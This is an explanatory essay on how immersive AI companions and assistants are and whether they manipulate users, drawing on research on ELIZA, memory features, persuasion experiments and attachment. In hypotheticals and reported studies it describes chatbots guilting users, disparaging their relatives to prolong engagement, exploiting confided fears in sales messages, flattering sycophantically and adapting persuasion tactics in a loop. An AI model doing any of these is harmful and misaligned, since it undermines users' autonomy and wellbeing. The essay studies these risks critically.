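# The immersiveness of AI assistants and companions, and the risk that users are manipulated

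## What do immersion and manipulation mean in a conversation with an AI?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to produce plausible replies. Most people use them for tasks like looking something up or drafting an email, but some also talk to them for hours, as they would to a friend, a partner or a character in a story. Researchers and lawmakers worry that these conversations absorb people unusually deeply, and that absorbed people are easier to manipulate. These worries are hard to judge without first defining "immersion" and "manipulation", since each word has several competing definitions.

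People confided in chatbots long before language models existed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put some of the parts into a stock reply (Weizenbaum, 1966). Given "It seems that you hate me", it could match "you" and "me", keep the word between them and print "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or reused something from earlier. The best-known version imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's words back into questions. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a patient who hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist is ignorant of boats.

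Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA and knew that it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. This is one anecdote from the program's author, and she may just have wanted privacy from her boss. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, point out that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of ELIZA's famous published dialogue, and archive drafts suggest that someone tidied up that dialogue before publication. By 1976 Weizenbaum was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", but his secretary's request is weak evidence for that claim.

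In Weizenbaum's explanation, users created much of the illusion themselves. In the published dialogue, every reply except the last responds only to the line just before it, so any continuity comes from the reader. Users were also told to imagine a problem and pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and the replies quickly got worse once they dropped the role.

### Immersion in plain text

Psychologists tend to use "immersion" to mean deep absorption in an activity, with reduced awareness of everything else. *Defining Immersion*, a literature review, gives almost the same definition and treats immersion as a state of mind, not a property of a device. Engineers often use the word differently. For the virtual reality researcher Mel Slater, immersion is what the equipment delivers, and equipment is more immersive the more senses it reaches and the more faithfully it tracks the body.

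Nilsson, Nordahl and Serafin (2016), in *Immersion revisited*, sorted the definitions they found in research on virtual reality, video games and fiction into three groups:

- System immersion is Slater's notion, the sensory reach of the technology.
- Narrative immersion is absorption in a story, whether because the reader wants to know what happens next, has a vivid sense of the place or cares about the characters.
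- Challenge-based immersion is the intense focus that comes from a task that stretches a person's abilities without exceeding them. Researchers on immersive learning have since renamed it "agency", as Morgado (2025) notes in *Immersion for AI*, to take in meaningful choices as well as difficult ones.

Each of these sources of immersion can occur without the others. Someone waiting for a friend in an empty virtual car park has plenty of system immersion but nothing to be absorbed in. A great novel or a Sudoku puzzle can be absorbing with almost no technology. Nilsson and colleagues also give the example of *Dungeons & Dragons*, a tabletop game in which players speak for characters and decide what they do. It can supply both story and challenge without any equipment. A text chat with a fictional character seems closest to this, with the chatbot replacing the other players. A chatbot could therefore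 be immersive even though it is only words on a screen.

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story through attention, imagery and emotion, as when a reader gets "lost in a book". Social presence is the feeling of being with another social being. It is one form of what researchers call presence, which Matthew Lombard and Theresa Ditton defined as "the perceptual illusion of nonmediation", meaning that the person momentarily stops noticing the technology in between.

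Suppose Dana is making up a story late one evening with a chatbot that plays Tomas, the keeper of a mountain hut. The chatbot writes, "The lamp is almost out and someone is knocking. You were brave when you told me about your sister. Do you open the door?" Dana types, "I open it. Thank you for remembering that."

System immersion is close to zero here, since Dana sees only a few lines of text on her phone and can still see the room around her. The knock creates narrative immersion because she wants to know who is outside. The question about the door gives her agency because the story doesn't continue until she decides. If she pictures the dark hut, feels uneasy and fails to notice that her kettle has boiled, she is transported. Her thanks are a sign of social presence, since people don't usually thank a book. She could also feel social presence without a story, such as when she thanks a chatbot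 for help with a tax form. Transportation and social presence are separate experiences, so a study that measures one has not measured the other.

### Treating the program as someone

Dana may go further and conclude that Tomas remembered her sister because he cares about her. This is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, intentions or a mind to something that is not human. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish it from anthropomorphic design, a company's choice to give a system a name, a voice, emotional language or the word "I". Such design encourages users to make this attribution. Researchers use the term "ELIZA effect" for users reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify.

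Freire and colleagues think that knowing the other party is a machine may not be enough to stop people responding as if to a mind, which fits the story of the secretary. They also cite research suggesting that people can respond socially to things they do not regard as human-like at all. Dana could sincerely say "I know it's a program" and still feel that she had company. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever see an important difference between old and new systems: the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but survives long exchanges with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that a longer-lasting impression is not necessarily more accurate. Better dialogue might simply strengthen the ELIZA effect.

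A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a performer or character, such as a viewer's affection for a television presenter who doesn't know the viewer exists. Writers often apply the term to chatbots, and it fits in one respect, since nobody has shown that anything on the chatbot's side cares about the user. It fits badly in other respects. A presenter says the same words to everyone and never replies, while a chatbot answers each user individually, can store what the user tells it and can bring it up a week later. This matters for manipulation because a chatbot can adjust what it says to one user's weak spots, which a presenter cannot do.

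### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting or bypassing a person's judgement instead of informing it. It differs from rational persuasion, which offers reasons that the other person can weigh and reject, and from coercion, which leaves a person's judgement intact but removes every acceptable option except one. If an app threatened to delete Tomas and all his stored conversations unless Dana paid, her decision to pay might be perfectly well reasoned. Deception means intentionally causing someone to believe something that the deceiver thinks is false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as one kind of manipulation, because manipulation can also use the truth. For example, someone could manipulate a friend into skipping a flight by listing real, recent crashes.

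It isn't always clear what counts as manipulation. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets appeal to emotion and may tell smokers nothing new, yet many people would hesitate to call them manipulative.

Carroll and colleagues break manipulation by AI systems down into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Suppose, for example, the company behind Tomas trains its model to make conversations longer. Dana mentions that she is visiting her sister on Saturday, and the chatbot replies, "Are you sure? She never listens to you the way I do."

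A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through a change in the person. Here the reply lowers Dana's opinion of her sister, so she stays at home on Saturday and chats for longer, which raises the reward. This path shows that the behaviour would raise the reward, but not that training produced it. The reply could instead be an imitation of a jealous boyfriend in a novel.

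For Carroll and colleagues, a system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. It does not need a conscious wish. A single odd reply could be chance, but that would be a poor explanation if the model criticised users' friends and relatives across thousands of conversations and stopped once this no longer made conversations longer.

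*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Dana can read every word of the reply, but she can't see that the company rewards long conversations. Carroll and colleagues admit that it is unclear which kind of ignorance should count, since users may not know how a system chooses its replies, how a company trained it or even that it is operating.

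*Harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. On one definition, the reply harmed Dana if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. That seems likely if her sister is kind, but if her sister is cruel to her, a weekend at home might have done her good. An outsider can't tell whether the reply harmed her without taking a view on how she should live.

Covertness is the most problematic of the four. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while a person who knows about it and does not accept it has been coerced. This leaves little room to call a guilt trip manipulation, since people often recognise one and give in anyway. Some companion apps send guilt-laden replies when users say goodbye, and these look manipulative even though the guilt is obvious. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore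 treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation. Another solution is to specify what is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user does not know about, and on that reading an obvious guilt trip can still count if it serves a concealed purpose.

### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be intentional even between humans, and Carroll and colleagues compare two positions. Daniel Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. For Marcia Baron, a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to reach it, but need not realise that the method is manipulative. On her view, a salesman who sincerely thinks he is "just being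 friendly" could still be manipulating his customer.

If manipulation by a chatbot requires intent, somebody has to measure intent in a machine, and researchers have not agreed on how to do that. If it doesn't, the definition includes accidents, such as a harmful reply that a system produces once while trying out behaviours at random. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* takes a middle position by looking for a systematic pattern, without assuming that the system reasons as a human does. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a lawyer could instead impute intention from the designers, the product's purpose, the user, or effects that someone should have foreseen, as in negligence.

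When a designer writes the guilt-inducing message by hand, it is a dark pattern, a design that steers users towards what serves the provider and against their own intention. The designer intends that effect. The case is harder when a model learns the same message in training without anyone asking for it. Dana's judgement suffers equally either way, so a systematic pattern seems to be enough to count as manipulation when we are asking what happens to users, though intention matters more when a court has to decide whom to blame.

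### Assistants, companions and their users

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a study led by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that people direct in ordinary language and that plans and carries out sequences of actions for them, in line with their expectations. An AI companion, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a conversational system that a company designs, or a person uses, for an ongoing personal relationship.

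The distinction between assistants and companions is less clear in use, and Gabriel and colleagues themselves expect assistants to serve as counsellors and companions too. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, defines the two types separately but concludes that the distinction is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying language models and from design features that both types can have. That seems right about the technology, but the label may still indicate something about who signs up and what they hope to find.

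ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News. By November it had 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). A weekly user may have asked only one question, so these totals are little help in judging how absorbed users are.

Surveys give a better idea of what people do. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them daily and 4% used them "almost constantly". ChatGPT reached 44% of adults, while one in ten or fewer used Character.AI. Practical purposes led the list in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026):

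| Purpose | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% |
| Tasks at work | 38% (of employed adults) |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% |
| Medical advice | 20% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Companionship | 4% |

Far more adults use ChatGPT than seek emotional support from any chatbot, but 4% of US adults is still around ten million people. JCOTS gives 14% for companionship and emotional support together, which appears to be the sum of Pew's last two figures and may count some people twice. Estimates also depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how. In a UK trial, for example, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship or support. JCOTS cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts emotional use among the youngest adults at about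 twice the rate for all adults.

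## Is conversational AI more immersive than earlier media?

People have spent whole evenings absorbed in novels, television and video games, so if chatbots are more immersive, they presumably offer something these older media lack. The table below compares typical products on seven features, though almost every row has exceptions. For example, some video games now use language models to write their characters' lines.

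| Feature | Novel | Television | Video game | Social media | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to what the user just said or did | No | No | Yes, mostly in ways that developers wrote in advance | Other people may reply | Yes, with newly written text |
| Memory of the user across sessions | No | Viewing history, on streaming services | Saved progress | History of clicks and views | Often, including things the user confided |
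| Persona the user can shape | No | No | Often, but usually the player's own character | Only by choosing whom to follow | Yes, in ordinary words |
| Availability | Always | Always, with streaming | Usually always | Always, but a particular person may not answer | Always, apart from outages and usage limits |
| Voice and moving images | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Contacts the user first | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, with notifications | In some apps |
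| Emotion directed at this user | No | No | Sometimes, from a script | From other people | Yes, written for this user |

Most of these features are old, but few products combine them all. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) similarly compares AI companions with the objects, celebrities, pets and humans that people become attached to. In this scheme, a friend can sympathise but isn't always available and may judge you, while a pet is available and doesn't judge but can't really understand what you tell it. Only the AI companion has all seven of the qualities that De Freitas lists. However, these are one researcher's classifications, not measurements, and a long list of features doesn't prove that the product absorbs anyone.

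### What each feature adds

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, not just the last message. If a user types that her character is holding a bread knife, the next reply can mention the knife, and so can a reply twenty lines later. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA couldn't do this, and a video game can do it only if its developers programmed a response to the knife. The model can only use text that fits in its context window, the maximum amount it can process at once. Anything outside the window is lost unless other software saves it.

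Memory across sessions depends on that other software. A conversation does not normally change the model itself, so by default a new chat has no information from earlier ones. Products add memory by saving notes about the user and including them in the model's input later. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what these notes contain, using the chat histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. ChatGPT saves its notes with an internal tool called "bio", and the data from 65 of the users contained 2,050 entries in total.

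Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries. ChatGPT started the other 96% by itself, which OpenAI's policy allows when information might be useful later. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few that users phrased differently. Users have some control because they can read, correct and delete entries, but mostly after ChatGPT has saved them and only if they look.

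About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained especially sensitive kinds, most often about health. OpenAI says that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless the user asks. Just over half of the entries (52%) described the user's mental life, mostly their desires, but one entry recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. A language model labelled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators more often on the psychological categories (93%) than on personal data (74%).

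Dash and colleagues considered 84% of the entries directly grounded in what users had written, based on overlapping words, which is a fairly lenient test. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", for example, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess but not something the user said. A second model checked whether each entry followed from the user's history and rated 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, in some cases because it lacked access to a file the user had uploaded. The study did not measure how users felt about being remembered, but it shows that ChatGPT tends to keep lasting goals and wishes over passing moods. A character like Tomas would need these lasting details to ask about Dana's sister a week later.

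Users can also choose the persona they talk to. ChatGPT has custom instructions and user-made "GPTs", Google's Gemini has "Gems", and Character.AI lets people write their own characters. The user describes the persona in ordinary language, and the software puts that description before the conversation each time the model writes a reply. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 169 people in the US and UK who had customised a chatbot in a lasting way. Most (83%) wanted a more useful tool, while 40% wanted emotional support or companionship. Some said that customising made them feel closer to the chatbot, gave them a sense of ownership or led to longer conversations. Others wanted it to be less human, including one who wrote, "I'd rather it be colder, so I feel a bit more in control".

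Everyone in the survey had chosen to customise, so we can't tell from it whether customising creates closeness or whether people who already feel close are more likely to customise. Skjuve and colleagues do cite an experiment in which people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and forgave its mistakes more readily. But many of their survey respondents still saw the AI as only a tool, whatever personality they had given it.

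Conversational AI is new in that it replies like a friend and, like a book, is available at any hour. A company can run many copies of a model at once, so one user's long conversation doesn't keep another waiting. This constant availability removes some natural stopping points, such as the end of a chapter or a friend's bedtime. A chatbot will keep replying for as long as the user keeps typing and the service allows it.

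Voice is usually added to a text model. One program turns the user's speech into text, the language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Some newer models process sound directly. Voice increases system immersion, as does an avatar, which adds a face or body on the screen. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind review of human-like AI, cites research on voice assistants that links realistic voices to a stronger sense of social presence than synthetic ones.

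A chatbot that writes first may seem to have been thinking about the user, although a language model produces text only when another program calls it. In a typical design, a timer goes off, the software prompts the model for an opening line, and the app sends that line as a notification. If the app has saved notes about the user, the line could be "How did it go with your sister?" Social media apps have sent notifications for years, but those usually report what another person has done, whereas a chatbot's message comes from the same system as the apparent friend. Skjuve and colleagues mention starting contact among the features that earlier studies of user experience recommended to designers.

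Expressed emotion is the most human-like feature of conversational AI. Akbulut and colleagues list 19 features that may lead people to see an AI system as human, and many involve feelings or relationships. A system can claim an inner state ("I'm sad to hear you're not doing well"), claim a relationship with the user ("You're my best friend") or say it depends on the user ("I feel lonely when you're not around"). The list also includes having a personal history, holding opinions, remembering facts about the user and having a human name, face or voice.

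Companies choose some of these cues deliberately, such as the name, the voice or a "typing" icon borrowed from messaging apps. Others come from the training text, which people wrote about their own lives. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis in which a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contained statements that would seem human-like if a machine made them, such as saying it had cried at a film. A model can therefore make such claims even if nobody planned it. Developers train most general-purpose assistants to deny being human or having feelings, while companion apps often encourage the opposite impression. The catalogue doesn't rank the features, but it includes a caution that some cues have much more effect than others.

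### Why text can be enough

A system can produce 13 of the 19 features in that catalogue with words alone. Words can be enough for narrative immersion because readers fill in much of what the text leaves out.

*GELLI* (Symonette, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a system that generates role-play scenes for people learning Japanese. The learner wears a headset and talks to a character in a setting such as a café. The character speaks and a narrator describes what the character does, but the pictures don't move. Several learners said they imagined the missing facial expressions. When the narrator mentioned that a character had tilted her head, one learner felt sorry and wanted to repeat the sentence. Others drew on memories of real cafés and shops in Japan, and some said they had to decide to believe in the scene before it worked.

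Learners also said the illusion broke when a character looked like a cartoon in one scene and more realistic in the next, and when three scenes in the same classroom seemed to take place in different rooms. The problem in these cases was inconsistency, not a lack of realism. Symonette and colleagues argue that simple images leave more to the imagination and are less likely to contradict the story. By this reasoning, plain text has an advantage, because Dana sees no picture of Tomas's hut that could contradict the one she imagines.

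Sights and sounds still matter. *Big World, Little Me* (2026) compared a first-person video about height-related accessibility barriers with a set of still slides. People who watched the video were about two standard deviations more engaged in the story, a very large difference for an experiment of this kind. Movement may not explain all of it, because the video played at a fixed pace while the slide viewers clicked through at their own. Still, adding video to a chatbot could make a substantial difference, even though text chats already appeal to people.

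### Features in combination

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) argue in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that AI companions feel different from earlier media because they combine a rich personality, the ability to answer back and a shared history with the user. Characters in novels could already have the first, and the early chatbot ELIZA had the second. The researchers searched 895,600 Reddit posts from 260 communities, using keywords and a language model to find posts that teenagers had probably written about relationships with chatbots. This gave them 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which they sorted into topics by computer. They then read and grouped the topics by hand.

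The researchers propose that three components create perceived reciprocity, the impression that the chatbot is taking part in the relationship too. The chatbot responds at once to what each user says, which gives the exchange a "responsive present". Retained context gives it a "shared past". A stable persona, with its own name, style and apparent feelings, makes it seem that there is someone on the other side. A chatbot can have one component without the others. If Tomas answered every message well but forgot Dana's name each night, their exchange would have a responsive present but no shared past.

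The posts contain examples of each part. One user could get support immediately instead of waiting for an appointment. Another kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten. A third wanted a familiar character back after a change, including its emojis and excited punctuation. Some users wrote that they knew the chatbot was artificial but still felt guilty about letting it down. The most striking account of immersion came from a user who sometimes had trouble deciding whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat.

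These accounts make the theory plausible, but they don't test it. The researchers selected posts with keywords about attachment, distress and overuse, so people with untroubled or boring experiences are probably missing. They also inferred the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of school and could not verify them. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to remove one component at a time, for instance by giving some users a companion without memory, and measure how absorbed users became. A comparison with other media would also need accounts from people who love novels or games, since some of them may confuse fiction and memory too. Namvarpour and colleagues present perceived reciprocity as a way of studying these relationships and do not claim that it causes attachment on its own.

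### Chatbots against other media

Very few studies compare how absorbed people are in a chatbot and in another medium. In the most direct comparison with video, forty of the Japanese learners used both the role-play system and expert-made practice videos with the same learning goals, on the same headset. The role-play gave them a stronger sense of being in the place, in the story and with someone, and they were more emotionally engaged. However, they understood the story less well with the role-play, and their attentional focus did not differ significantly between the two.

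That last result matters because immersion is mainly a matter of attention. The role-play seems to have added presence and feeling without capturing more attention. But the videos were language lessons, which aren't gripping, so they were an easy comparison to beat. The system also had a voice and pictures, so it doesn't represent text chats well.

Two other studies used only text. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the same facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based adventure game. On a five-point scale, average engagement was 4.14 for the chatbot, 4.00 for the game and 3.64 for the essay. These differences were not statistically significant, and with only 43 people split across three formats, they could easily be due to chance. The game also replied to whatever players typed and scored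 nearly as high as the chatbot, so any effect may come from interactivity in general rather than from conversation.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had many more participants, with 1,007 in one experiment and 894 in another. It tested a writing aid, not a chatbot. The aid asks about a person's life, writes the opening of a story in which, for example, a cyberattack on satellites disrupts that person's day, and suggests the next few words whenever the person pauses. Compared with people who read an expert's story on the same issue, those who wrote about themselves felt the issue was closer to their own lives, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

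They were no more transported into the story than this closeness could explain. The researchers measured closeness and transportation at the same time, so they had to assume that closeness came first. Even so, the result suggests that a personal story feels relevant but isn't necessarily more absorbing in other ways. Personal details can also misfire, as when one of the system's suggestions involved a phone call to an aunt who had died.

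All of these sessions were short, and a person could be fascinated by a chatbot for an hour and never open it again. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) covered a longer period. It randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games (Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword). Both tasks involved typing words alone on an app or website that offered small rewards and advertised a subscription. Of the 183 adults, 155 finished. Both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week, with the help of bonus payments.

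Four weeks after the trial and its payments ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on, and 65 people in each group answered. Forty of the word-game players (62%) had kept playing, but only 14 of the Replika users (22%) had kept chatting, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. At the time of the follow-up, 26 people were still playing and six were still chatting. Among those who carried on, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they continued.

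Guingrich and Graziano predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games, and it turned out to be less so. This is good evidence against the idea that a companion chatbot hooks most people who try it. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, because these participants were paid to use one. The researchers also asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which rules out some of the conversations that might create a bond. Wordle also sets a high bar for habit formation, because it has a new puzzle every day that takes only a few minutes.

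The trial also measured habit rather than immersion. Someone can do a crossword every morning while half listening to the radio, or spend one night absorbed in a chatbot's story and then delete the app, so a habit doesn't show how absorbed a person is. To answer the question directly, Guingrich and Graziano would have needed to measure transportation or attention during use, which they did not do.

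In their other results, averages may hide differences between people. Overall, chatting with Replika did not significantly change loneliness, social health or relationships compared with playing word games. But people who most wanted company at the start tended to attribute more human qualities to Replika, and people who attributed more of them reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships with other people. These are correlations, and the effects are self-reported. Participants also attributed some human qualities to the word games, so the tendency to see minds in things is not unique to chatbot users.

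Longer studies with a comparison of this kind are rare. Guingrich and Graziano review several earlier longer studies, including a four-week trial that compared voice with text, but most had no control group. In one from 2021, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and they liked it less and told it less about themselves as time went on. Mitsuku was much cruder than today's systems, so the result may not apply to them, but novelty can be mistaken for immersion in the first week. None of the studies described here compared a companion with a novel, a television series or a social media feed over several weeks.

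Figures on session length can't fill this gap. The average minutes per user that companies and analysts publish are market data about people who chose the product, and each firm may define a session differently. A long session is also a poor sign of absorption. De Freitas describes an interview study of 14 Replika users in which daily sessions lasted from minutes to hours, and some users left the app open while they worked.

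## Does immersion make people easier to manipulate?

The worry is that absorption, or the relationship that grows out of it, weakens a user's judgement when a chatbot pushes her towards something. Absorption alone is not the problem, since people can be absorbed in a novel without being manipulated. Researchers have proposed several ways immersion could weaken judgement, but most depend on a step that nobody seems to have tested with AI companions. Experiments on persuasion by AI are more informative, though they mostly concern political opinions and chatbots that users have no particular feelings about.

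### Five routes from absorption to influence

Suppose Tomas, the hut keeper whom Dana's chatbot plays, tells her that the bank in the valley ruined his father and that sensible people keep their savings in gold. If Dana read this in an advertisement, she would probably find reasons to doubt it. But she is busy picturing his father outside the locked bank, so she doesn't counter-argue, which means thinking up objections to a message while taking it in. A week later, she feels vaguely that banks are unsafe.

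*Does the Story Matter?* (Devasia, Zhao and Lee, 2025) reviews the theory of narrative persuasion behind this example. In Emily Moyer-Gusé's model, people who are absorbed in a story and identify with a character react less against controversial ideas, argue less with ideas they would normally reject and do less to avoid opposing views. Michael Slater and Donna Rouner make the stronger claim that people can't be absorbed in a story (or "transported") and argue against it at the same time. This theory is hard to test, because anyone who resists a story can be counted as insufficiently absorbed. Still, people who were more absorbed in a story also tended to be more persuaded by it, and Slater and Rouner found that stories worked better than factual arguments, especially on people who disagreed with the message.

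The least certain step in the argument is whether this carries over to a chat, where Dana has to answer and can object each time. Devasia and colleagues had 123 young adults play escape-room games about misinformation, but they measured how absorbed the players were, not how much they counter-argued. There is also some evidence that stories are not especially persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked human persuaders how they had tried to change people's minds about politics. Most had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and their conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. However, an anecdote about immigration policy is much less immersive than an evening in Tomas's hut.

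Social norms could also give a chatbot influence. People are polite to machines, and they may feel a duty to look after one that seems to be suffering. If Tomas says that his firewood has run out and he can't bear another night alone, Dana may stay because leaving feels cruel. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture". In attachment theory, one system leads people to seek comfort when upset, and another leads them to give comfort when someone else seems upset. Dana therefore has two reasons to stay with a companion that comforts her and also appears to need her.

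Feeling this pull is a long way from making a decision against one's own interests. Some users reply politely to a companion's guilt-laden goodbye, but they give up very little by doing so. De Freitas predicts, but has not shown, that such appeals would work better on people whose attachment had been strengthened experimentally, for example through personalisation or repeated contact. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 432 US adults on whether norms such as care and hierarchy apply to AI as they do to humans, but a survey of expectations doesn't show what people do when a chatbot begs them to stay.

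There are also signs that users' sense of duty to chatbots is shallow. The philosopher Tom Roberts, whose work appears in the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, points out that people have few qualms about restarting one, wiping its memory or switching it off. They don't seem to worry that it gets bored while they are away.

Self-disclosure is a more practical concern. Dana tells Tomas that she is afraid of growing old alone like her aunt. The app saves this, and months later it sends her a message offering a premium subscription "so you never have to be alone like your aunt". For this to work, Dana has to confide something, the software has to keep it, the model has to predict what would move her, and the message has to persuade her better than an ordinary advertisement would.

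The early steps are realistic. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT saves many notes about its users' wishes and feelings, mostly without being asked to. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Some used an ordinary model, while others used one that drew on their earlier conversations or on a survey they had filled in. Personalisation changed people's attitudes and behaviour when they sought advice and shared information, so it can affect what a system learns about them.

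The last step is more doubtful. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites research suggesting that political microtargeting, which fits messages to each recipient's traits, has only modest effects. Campaigns usually know things like a voter's age and party, whereas Dana has revealed a specific fear. Her case could be different, but we don't have good evidence that it is.

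In *The Code That Binds Us*, an analysis of relationships with AI assistants, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that human-like cues and a long history of interaction can make an assistant feel like a trusted friend. Users might then follow its advice even when it is wrong. People usually trust human friends because of what those friends have done, such as giving good advice or making a sacrifice, but a chatbot can sound loyal from its first message.

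It isn't clear how much a personal bond adds to the trust people already place in machines. Manzini and colleagues cite research in which people followed a robot's instructions in an emergency even after watching it navigate badly. They presumably had no personal bond with the robot, so misplaced trust doesn't require one. To show that a bond matters, researchers would need to give the same bad advice to people with and without one and compare how many followed it.

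Finally, in a private conversation, nobody else is there to object. If a colleague recommended gold to Dana over dinner, someone else at the table might disagree, but in the chat there is only Tomas. A sycophantic model may also agree with whatever Dana says. Manzini and colleagues worry about "frictionless" relationships, in which an assistant never challenges its user and so gives her no reason to question her assumptions. They also mention the danger of self-reinforcing beliefs, as in social media echo chambers.

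This route works only if Dana doesn't hear objections anywhere else, and she can still phone her sister or read a newspaper. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the proportion of a persuader's claims that were false and whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This suggests that outside objections are valuable, because people who can't spot false claims by themselves need somebody else to point them out.

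### What would make the relationship appropriate?

Human friends also tell stories, look after each other, know each other's fears and talk in private. Nobody thinks that friendship is manipulative for that reason, so we need some way to tell a good relationship from an exploitative one. Manzini and colleagues take four values from the ethics of human relationships and treat them as minimum requirements:

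- Benefit means that the relationship does not consistently cost a person more than it gives.
- Flourishing means that it leaves room for the person to grow.
- Autonomy means that the person acts on motives of her own, with enough information and without undue pressure.
- Care means attention to the other person's needs, especially when one side depends on the other.

Manipulation mainly threatens autonomy. Manzini and colleagues use "emotional dependence" for an attachment so strong that the user would find it difficult or impossible to part with the assistant. Someone could exploit this attachment to make the user believe or choose something she would have rejected after careful thought. People also depend on each other, often unequally, but a human partner who behaves badly may face anger, disappointment or a loss of respect. Manzini and colleagues assume that current assistants have no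 feelings, which would make them immune to these sanctions.

People see human qualities in machines largely involuntarily, so a user could become dependent on an assistant even if the company never intended it. Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers test for emotional dependence and avoid deliberately encouraging it, as an assistant would by claiming that it missed the user. They suggest learning from therapists, who combine friendliness with emotional distance. They also doubt that accepting the terms and conditions once is enough. This seems right, since Dana accepted them before she had any feelings about Tomas.

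### Persuasion as a feedback loop

In *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, the technologist Louis Rosenberg combines several of these ideas into one mechanism, a feedback control system borrowed from engineering. A thermostat, for example, repeatedly measures the temperature of a house, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. Rosenberg worries about a version in which the user takes the place of the house and the target is a belief or a purchase.

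In this loop, the chatbot says something intended to influence the user, senses her reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. If Dana objects that gold pays no interest, Tomas offers figures about inflation. If she sounds anxious, he reassures her. A system with a microphone and camera could also use her tone of voice and facial expression, and one with memory could store which approaches worked on her last time.

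Rosenberg acknowledges that good salespeople already do this, but argues that AI will probably be much better at it. He cites an experiment in which people who debated GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. The increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. If half the people who debated a human had moved, the figure would imply about 65% for GPT-4, which would still be a substantial difference.

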